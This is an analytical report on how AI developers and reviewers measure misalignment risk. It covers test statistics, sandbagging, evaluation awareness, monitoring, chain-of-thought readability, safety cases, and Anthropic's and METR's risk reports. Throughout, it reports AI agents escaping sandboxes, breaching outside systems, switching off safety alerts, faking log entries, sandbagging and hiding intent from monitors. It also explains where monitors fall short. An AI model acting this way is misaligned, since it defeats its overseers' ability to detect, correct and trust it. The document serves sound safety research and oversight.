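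None of this rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year, until a large outage in January 1990. People knew how reliable the switches were because a great many had been in use for years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international standard for safety-critical electronics recommends statistical testing for its most demanding applications, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

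### A failure that happens only once

Engineers usually measure a failure rate by letting some failures happen. In the standard form of life testing that Butler and Finelli describe, the test stops after a chosen number of failures, at least one. Telephone engineers could study the 1990 outage and repair the system, but after a permanent loss of human control, nobody would be in a position to use the data.

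A realistic test is also hard to design. To find out what an agent would do with a real opportunity to take over a power grid, testers would have to offer it one, which nobody should do. A simulation is safe, but it may differ from a real opportunity in a way that changes what the agent does.

Extensive use without incident is also less reassuring than it seems. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a new circumstance that led one copy to seek power could lead most of them to do so in the same week. A million days of good behaviour before then would be closer to one long trial than to a million independent ones.

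Developers can instead measure smaller failures that might come before disempowerment, such as falsified records, unapproved access and resistance to being stopped. These happen often enough to estimate their rates. But turning those rates into a probability of disempowerment requires a theory of how the smaller failures lead to it, which is what Christiano and Thorstad disagree about.

### Unable or unwilling

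Tests can measure what a system is able to do or what it tends to do. Inability is stronger evidence of safety than good behaviour, because a pharmacy agent that cannot find a way into the hospital's accounts will not take them over, whatever it wants and whether or not it knows it is being tested. If the agent still fails badly when testers give it good tools and expert coaching, they have a margin of safety.

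A system could spoil such a test only by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra could sandbag without being detected when pushed to evade monitors in tests. Nobody has shown that it has done so of its own accord, but a developer can no longer fully trust that a poor score from such a model reflects its real ability.

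Evidence that models lack a dangerous ability also stops applying once a newer model gains it. Astra is the first model that OpenAI places at its Critical level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could argue that earlier models were too weak to do this, but for Astra it has to rely on the model's inclinations and on the other layers.

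Inclinations are harder to measure because they vary with the circumstances. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Changing the instructions cut the rate from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so a tester's conclusions about the model would have depended heavily on which version they used.

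OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. That is a big improvement, though even 500 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.6 per cent. Companies also have the most reason to train away well-known failures, so success on this test may not carry over to failures that nobody has seen yet.

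### What a pass is worth

A test of inclination is useful to the extent that misaligned systems fail it. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is misaligned, and that an aligned system passes 99 per cent of the time. If a misaligned system passes with probability q, Bayes' rule gives

P(misaligned | pass) = 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9 × 0.99)

The table shows how much depends on q.

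| Chance that a misaligned system passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 53% |

A misaligned system that has bad tendencies but no reason to hide them may belong in the first row. A deceptively aligned system belongs in the last row, where a pass hardly changes the probability. The test is still worth running in that case, because a fail raises the probability from 10 per cent to more than half.

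Running more tests helps if the results are independent. Twenty independent passes on the weakest kind of test in the table would reduce the 10 per cent to 1.6 per cent. But a system that passes because it recognises tests will probably recognise most of the twenty, so the last nineteen would add very little. A developer can also weaken its own evidence by retraining a model until it passes, because this may raise q. Tests that a developer builds after training are therefore better evidence. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI amended it to explain which tests it had built after training, and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

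The calculation also shows why good test results often fail to settle arguments. If misaligned systems pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass barely changes people's estimates of the probability of misalignment. Someone who begins at 50 per cent will move to 48 per cent, and someone who begins at 0.1 per cent will move to 0.09 per cent. If misaligned systems passed only 10 per cent of the time, the first person would drop to about 9 per cent, which ought to change many of their other views.

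### Tests that models recognise

For a deceptive system, q depends mainly on how often it can tell that it is being tested. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which summarises research by Apollo and OpenAI, reports behaviour consistent with hidden misalignment in controlled tests of several leading models. It also reports that a new kind of training, in which a model reads safety principles and reasons about them before acting, made covert actions about 30 times rarer in some models. A drop that large is encouraging, but the figure alone doesn't show whether it came from better conduct or better recognition of tests.

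In 2026, Apollo used six test environments to measure how often models' written reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated. At a high reasoning-effort setting, Astra's reasoning did so in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

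Suppose a misaligned system always behaves well when it recognises a test and passes 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognised 27.7 per cent of tests, it would pass about 35 per cent overall, and a pass would leave a 3.8 per cent chance that the system was misaligned. If it recognised 50.6 per cent, that chance would be 5.9 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because Apollo counted awareness that models put into words. A model might recognise a test without saying so, or mention the possibility and then ignore it.

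A model can be aware of grading or monitoring without changing its behaviour. The agents in July, for example, thought about their scorer constantly and still misbehaved. OpenAI distinguishes between a model that reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it and one that acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result, and only the second makes a test misleading.

Awareness can make a bad result less informative as well. The AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it knows they are fake, the 60 bad runs are much weaker evidence of danger. However, the institute noted earlier incidents in which models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their limits. A model that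 attacks only targets it believes are fake could therefore still do damage if it mistakes a real target for a fake one.

One remedy is to build tests from real work, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor at that kind of work, so it supports a claim of risk reduction, but it doesn't establish a risk bound.

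### What a silent monitor shows

Monitoring avoids the problem of representativeness because it observes the system in real use, and it collects evidence for as long as the system runs. But the formula 3/(dn) applies to monitors as well as to graders, so a month without alarms means little unless we know d, the share of misbehaviour that the monitor detects. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and switched off alerts, so a lack of alarms can even result from misbehaviour.

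A monitor can catch every harmful task by flagging every task, so its detection rate is meaningless without its false alarm rate. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor flags nine of the ten along with 1 per cent of the harmless tasks. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, too many for a team of people to investigate, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand will be real.

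OpenAI's answer is the staged system described in the first section, in which lightweight detectors pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI reviewers. According to a company post of 29 October, summarised by NDTV Profit, OpenAI checks the first stage by also sending the next stage a random 5 per cent of the activity that the detectors clear. If the reviewers found three bad cases in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the detectors had missed about sixty. The estimate would leave out any misbehaviour that the reviewers also miss.

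False alarms also limit how fast people respond. OpenAI admitted in the same post that it could not run urgent alerts around the clock for every kind of work. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models may wake someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach people only during office hours, and the company has turned off urgent alerts for its own staff's use of Codex. Urgent alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes.

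The company tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented records. Its post reported that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two sister models, though the company had tuned the instructions for Sol. The post gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much any of the monitors miss.

### Replaying July

According to the post, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the July evaluations where the Hugging Face attack began. When the company later replayed the recorded behaviour with its expanded system running, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox. Business Today reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

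The good result suggests that the July records contained enough warning signs and that OpenAI mainly lacked a monitor to read them. But it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this attack and its engineers knew what they were looking for. A bad result would have been strong evidence against the monitor, since it would have missed an attack that was already known.

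The recorded agents could not react to the monitors, whereas live agents might notice them and behave differently. The replay also cannot show how staff would have responded to an alert. In the real run, staff heard about the message board in June and let the run continue, so an early alert would have helped only if somebody had understood it. Thirty hours would normally include some office hours, though perhaps not over a weekend. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay.

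The September incident, which the monitors caught within 15 minutes, was smaller but is better evidence. It happened during live training, through a route that OpenAI had not known was open, so nobody could have adjusted the monitor for it in advance. But it is only one success. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who began with no knowledge of the monitor's reliability and saw it catch one attempt out of one should put the probability that it catches the next at two thirds.

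Even that may be generous, because OpenAI learns of an escape mainly when something detects it. If the monitors had missed three other escapes that month, the public record might look the same. To measure the detection rate, a developer needs cases it can count independently of its monitors, such as attacks that a separate team plants without warning the people on duty. Planted attacks are also limited, because a future system may misbehave in ways the team did not imagine.

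### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Many of these monitors depend on reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often stated their intention to cheat openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading the chain of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what happened in July.

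The same reasoning is most valuable to a monitor when the agent's actions are ambiguous. A monitor doesn't need to read the pharmacy agent's reasoning to see that deleting the hospital's accounts is harmful. But if the agent orders slightly too little of a drug, the order looks the same whether the agent made an honest mistake or wanted to create a shortage. OpenAI gives a similar example from its own work, in which a model deliberately does poor safety research.

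Developers can destroy this evidence by penalising models for what it reveals. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training run triggers its misalignment monitors, and keeps the sample in training. This protects the evidence, but a reward that the model earned by cheating still reinforces the cheating.

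Even so, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its written reasoning tends to be shorter and to reveal less about misbehaviour, and it has more control over what it writes. It sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra respects security limits better than Sol does. Monitors that saw a model's actions as well as its reasoning were generally harder to fool, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

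Measurements of a model's conduct depend on how much of its misbehaviour monitors can see. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in the simulated programming work. If those flags came partly from monitors that read its reasoning, and the monitors caught only two thirds as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, then Astra misbehaved about three quarters as often as Sol. If they caught half as large a share, the two models misbehaved about equally often. These corrections are hypothetical, and one finding points the other way, since monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Even so, a developer has to measure visibility and conduct together before it can claim progress on either.

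OpenAI has not fully explained the decline. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and it links the change to Astra's growing ability to solve problems without writing anything down. Some safety experts told Fortune that they were alarmed by Astra's looped design, in which a network processes information through the same layers repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the design. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause the change in Astra's control over its reasoning.

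If later models continue in this direction, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has said it will not accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. One option is to rely more on detectors that read a network's internal activity, which work even when the model writes nothing. OpenAI already uses them as its first filter but is still assessing whether they can detect new kinds of misalignment.

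## Safety cases and published risk reports

In industries where a failure can kill people, engineers often have to set out their evidence that a system is safe, in a document called a safety case, before anyone may use it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and that carmakers, hospitals and managers of tall buildings have since adopted it. AI researchers began to borrow the idea in earnest in 2024. Anthropic now publishes long arguments about the risk from its models, and outside reviewers have examined several of these arguments.

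### From a stack of protections to an argument

In a safety case, a developer argues that its protections make a system safe enough, rather than only listing them. The developer starts with a *top claim* and divides it into sub-claims, each narrow enough to check against evidence. It also states its assumptions and answers *rebuttals*, which are reasons to think that a step in the argument fails. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, want developers to be able to explain why their systems are "safe enough", meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk. The top claim therefore needs a limit on risk, which somebody has to choose.

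A safety case needs an argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 attacks planted by staff. This result supports the claim that the monitor would catch a misaligned agent, but only if the planted attacks resemble what the agent would do. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases for putting evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between.

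For example, a software company might want an AI agent to fix faults in its billing system for six months. The top claim of its safety case could be that the agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining lasting control of the company's servers in that time.

| Step | Evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| There is at most a 1 per cent chance that the agent will try. | It never tried in thousands of test tasks. | Honest test behaviour |
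| If it tries, the sandbox fails at most 10 per cent of the time. | Other models attacked the sandbox and seldom got out. | A capability limit: the agent is no better at escaping than those models |
| If it escapes, the monitor and staff fail to stop it at most 10 per cent of the time. | Staff planted attacks and timed the response. | A capability limit: the agent can't hide its actions better than the planted attacks did |
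| Multiplying the three figures gives 1 in 10,000. | Separate teams built the sandbox and the monitor. | Independence |
| The agent has no other route to lasting control. | Staff and outside experts looked for one. | The thoroughness of the search |

One rebuttal is that the agent recognised the tests. Taking this seriously might raise the estimated chance of an attempt to 20 per cent, and the total risk to 1 in 500. Another is that an agent clever enough to beat the sandbox would probably know how to avoid the monitor too. If the monitor and staff then failed half the time, this would raise the total risk further, to 1 in 100. Together, the two rebuttals multiply the risk by a hundred, and both would be true of an agent that is very capable and hides its aims.

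The company could answer with better evidence, such as tests based on real work. It could also claim less by letting the agent suggest repairs and having a person install them, which would often take less work than proving that the original plan was safe.

### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might use into four kinds. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of growing capability on each.

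| Kind | What the developer argues | As systems become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. | The argument fails once the system gains the ability. |
| Control | The protections would stop it if it tried. | The argument holds while the protections keep up. |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but won't. | The argument can still hold, but evidence for it is harder to get. |
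| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe. | The argument becomes available only with very capable advisers. |

The billing company relied on trustworthiness in its first step and on control in the next two. An inability argument would have been simpler. Developers relied on such arguments while their models were weak, but fewer of these arguments now hold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to show what the models cannot do.

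Anthropic still uses a narrower inability argument. The first claim about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model may be able to do great damage but unable to do it unnoticed. This argument will hold for longer than the argument that models can't do great damage, but it has the same weakness, because a model that was good at acting covertly might also be good at concealing that ability in a test.

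A control argument depends on how capable a system is relative to its protections. The developer can strengthen the protections by building monitors from more capable models, but it then needs a reason to trust those monitors.

Trustworthiness is the only one of the first three kinds of argument that doesn't require the system to be weaker than something else, because an honest agent can become more capable without becoming dishonest. But trustworthiness is harder to establish in a more capable model, which can recognise more tests and hide more from its monitors.

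A deference argument hands the judgement to AI systems that understand the evidence better than people do. The developer would first have to show that these advisers were competent and honest, which takes a trustworthiness argument about them. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of the July attack on Hugging Face, it often gave the agents the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August report, which is sensible as an extra check but would be a poor basis for the main claim.

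So as capability grows, more of any safety case comes to depend on trustworthiness, the property that is hardest to test.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues come from safety assurance, the field in which engineers developed safety cases. They think AI researchers use the term without much of the method. In established practice, engineers work on a safety case from the first design stage until the system is retired. Writers on AI mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy, and answer with tests in which the developer found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash.

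Under their approach, a developer would have to justify decisions that it made long before release, such as whether to filter information about weapons out of the training data, or whether to build a network that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to read. The developer would also keep a *hazard log*, which lists each potential source of harm and the work being done to address it. A named *risk owner* would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For example, OpenAI and Apollo tested a training method in 2025 that reduced covert misbehaviour to under 1 per cent. In a conventional safety case, a risk owner would have to take responsibility for accepting the misbehaviour that remained.

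They also disagree with researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute who suggest that arguments about a company's culture and organisation matter only for systems of low capability. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a run continue after an alarm supports their objection, because a safety case covering only the model and its monitor would have missed that fault.

Their comparison with aircraft is weaker in one respect. A design decision is evidence that an aircraft is safe because engineers have well-tested theories of how metal, engines and air behave. Filtering training data shows that a developer is taking care, but nobody can calculate how much it lowers the chance of deceptive alignment. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not carry over to AI. Their worked example covers two hazards, deceptive alignment and knowledge of weapons,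 and arranges published research under development, deployment and later monitoring. It shows where the evidence would go but not how strong it must be.

It is also difficult to set a limit on acceptable risk. If a hazard is bad enough, multiplying its severity by even a tiny probability gives an enormous number, so no system could pass. Feakins and colleagues use the principle in British safety regulation that a risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable*. Under this principle, a company may stop adding protections when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This determines how much effort a company must make, but on its own it permits any risk that is too expensive to reduce. Somebody would also need to set a maximum acceptable risk, because a developer could do everything practicable and still have a 1 per cent chance of causing disempowerment.

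Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should instead concentrate on collecting evidence and publish risk reports. His worry is understandable, since an employee whose job is to argue that a product is safe will tend to look for reasons that it is. Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is describing a badly made safety case, and that a good one gathers evidence of risk throughout development. They are right about the ideal, but people have been making bad safety cases for a long time.

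### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), by the lawyer who led the inquiry, examined how the safety case had failed.

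Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his description of the actual safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. He criticised many other military safety cases for their length, obscure language, failure to concentrate on the major hazards, and use of consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports his view that the whole system had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

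One disaster can't show whether safety cases do more good than harm. Nancy Leveson, who tested with John Knight whether separately written programs fail independently, is a prominent critic of safety cases. Sujan et al. (2016) cite her work among studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee an industry. In a reply to Leveson, Wilkinson argued that complying with the rules was neither cheap nor easy, and that it forced companies to take much more responsibility for managing their risks. That is some evidence that companies made an effort, but it doesn't show that fewer people died.

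The Nimrod's record should worry AI developers in particular, because the fire risk was present throughout the fleet's thirty years of flying. That is far more operating experience than any AI model gets before its developer replaces it.

### Anthropic's verdicts

Anthropic's reports let us follow one company's argument through several generations of models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), considered whether misalignment might lead models to act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, for instance by quietly undermining the company's safety research. The table shows how Anthropic has described the overall risk from misaligned models since then.

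| Date | Models | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

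In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at its models' level of capability at the time, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

The models' system card at first gave the June risk rating as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. The mistake was innocent, but readers who saw only the summary could not have spotted it, because neither word corresponds to anything they could measure. Seven weeks later, the company raised the rating itself to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Staff were already using both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily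 inside the company, so keeping Model 2 from the public did not remove its risk.

### The argument in the August report

The 186-page August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an outside explanation of the report, notes that the argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three. Anthropic builds the argument from eight main claims and separates known misalignment from misalignment it may have missed. The second kind could be *pervasive*, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, or *context-dependent*, which would appear only in certain situations.

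Anthropic judges severe pervasive misalignment that it has missed to be very unlikely, and offers four lines of support:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The results of its alignment assessment make it unlikely.

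None of the four lines is enough on its own to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose each line had a 30 per cent chance of looking this good even if the model were badly misaligned. If those chances were independent, all four would look good only 0.8 per cent of the time. If one successful deception could account for all four, the figure would still be 30 per cent. The real position is somewhere in between. If earlier models had hidden their aims, the first line would be falsely reassuring, and if the new model did the same, the fourth could be too.

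Anthropic thinks that its protections would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. It claims only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from pervasive misalignment that it has missed. The company therefore relies mainly on its models being trustworthy, with its layered defences as a backup that might well fail in the worst case.

Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment, it warns, might also be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In the billing example, these are doubts about whether the model behaves honestly in tests and how limited its capabilities are.

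The report also discloses failures in the company's own procedures. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists several, including training that exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders, and a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. The security blog ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. A safety argument that relied on those classifiers during those months would have counted a layer that was partly missing. Haddon-Cave criticised a safety case whose makers did not look hard for faults, and Anthropic deserves credit for looking for these failures and publishing them. But the failures also show that a careful document can be wrong about whether a protection is working.

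### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the pilot. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. Its review of the case for Claude Opus 4.6 is the most instructive. Anthropic sent METR an unredacted report dated 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March. METR reviewed both, and recommends the February version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) because it covers the report as METR first received it.

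METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It found the evidence generally clear, but thought the reasoning was too weak in several places. It mainly disagreed about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect misalignment. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it had probably missed other similar cases. METR wanted deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

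METR found several sub-claims weak but still accepted the conclusion, so some of its confidence must have come from elsewhere. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new show of ability. That record is real evidence, and METR was right to separate it from Anthropic's argument. But a few weeks is a short time, and the same kind of reassurance misled people about the Nimrod.

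Anthropic found the three break-ins that it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in found in that set, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. So when METR wrote its review, an incident involving that model had already happened and nobody knew. This doesn't contradict the review, because the incident took place during a misconfigured test and not in public use. But it further weakens the reassurance from a lack of known incidents, which depends on how thoroughly people have searched for them. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned some 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as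 serious.

### The autumn reviews

METR's review of the misalignment argument in the August report came out on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence, but cannot check the evidence itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarised METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low.

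Anthropic gave METR much more material for the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

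This disagreement matters because an early warning threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low. If the company and its reviewer can look at the same data and disagree about whether the models have crossed the threshold, it is too vague to do that reliably. Anthropic writes the threshold and decides when its models have met it. It had also changed the threshold for automated research since its previous risk report.

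METR released a companion study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's main estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Faster progress shortens the time for which any inability argument holds.

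Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but let METR state its general conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would increase the danger by showing other companies how to develop AI faster. This is a serious concern, and it applies to many of the facts that a safety case would need. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes review by more people especially useful.

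A critical review also does not oblige the company to do anything. In an exchange that thezvi reprints, the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. British law, by contrast, requires companies that operate offshore oil platforms to produce a safety case.

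### Means, motive and opportunity

Reviews of this sort start from the developer's argument. METR instead wrote its own argument for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR tested the models, prepared a confidential report for each company and then wrote a public one about all four.

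METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents could carry out), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). These correspond roughly to the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments, since a developer could make its case by ruling out any one of the three.

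METR concluded that between 16 February and 16 March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make these robust enough to survive serious efforts to find and shut them down. By finding a plausible opportunity, METR implied that the companies' monitoring and security had gaps that an agent might use. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

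METR used the word "plausibly", and did not report that such a deployment had happened or how likely one was. The Hugging Face attack came less than four months after the period METR assessed, and it fits the finding reasonably well. OpenAI had started the agents involved, but nobody there knew for days what they were doing. The agents were also fragile, since many of them stopped at once on 12 July.

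Studying companies instead of single models is an improvement, because a model may do months of work inside a company before the public sees it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a company are much more promising than one at each release. The companies also had no right to approve the public report.

But the companies could leave the project unannounced at any time before they had approved the use of their private information. If a company with worse results had done so, readers would have seen a more reassuring report and had no way to tell. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, do not usually need the goodwill of the power stations they inspect. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried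 not to invite comparisons between the companies. It disclosed all this and stood by its findings.

### OpenAI's proposal

In September 2026, after its agents had escaped their isolation for a second time, OpenAI proposed that safety arguments should begin before release, with companies required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

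The first guidelines cover evidence that a safety case would need. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to check training data both by hand and with AI agents, and to measure how often models recognise tests, halting training if the rate passes a set limit. Developers would also keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite, a sensible response to some agents faking entries in their records in July. An urgent alert would automatically pause the run and call a member of staff.

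OpenAI's guidelines start with training, which partly answers the objection that AI safety cases come too late. However, they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out use inside the company and by the public, where a model has more access. They also set out good practice without a top-level claim, so a developer could follow all of them without saying how much risk it was accepting.

On 18 November OpenAI announced that its new processes included safety cases and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Outsiders can judge how far these safety cases have moved beyond the September aspiration only if OpenAI publishes one.

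### Which grade of claim each document supports

The grades in the table are those set out earlier: risk reduction, a risk bound, justified confidence and conditional proof.

| Document | Main assertion | Grade that its public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September guidelines | These practices make training safer. | Risk reduction, as a reasonable expectation |
| Anthropic's reports, October 2025 to June 2026 | The risk is very low. | A vague risk bound that depends on expert judgement |
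| Anthropic's August 2026 report | The risk is low. | A vague risk bound, with clearer reasoning and more known gaps |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. | A bound on what agents could do in early 2026, and none on the chance of harm |
| METR's November review | Catastrophic risk from the July models was low. | Perhaps justified confidence for METR, but only a vague bound for readers who can't see the evidence |

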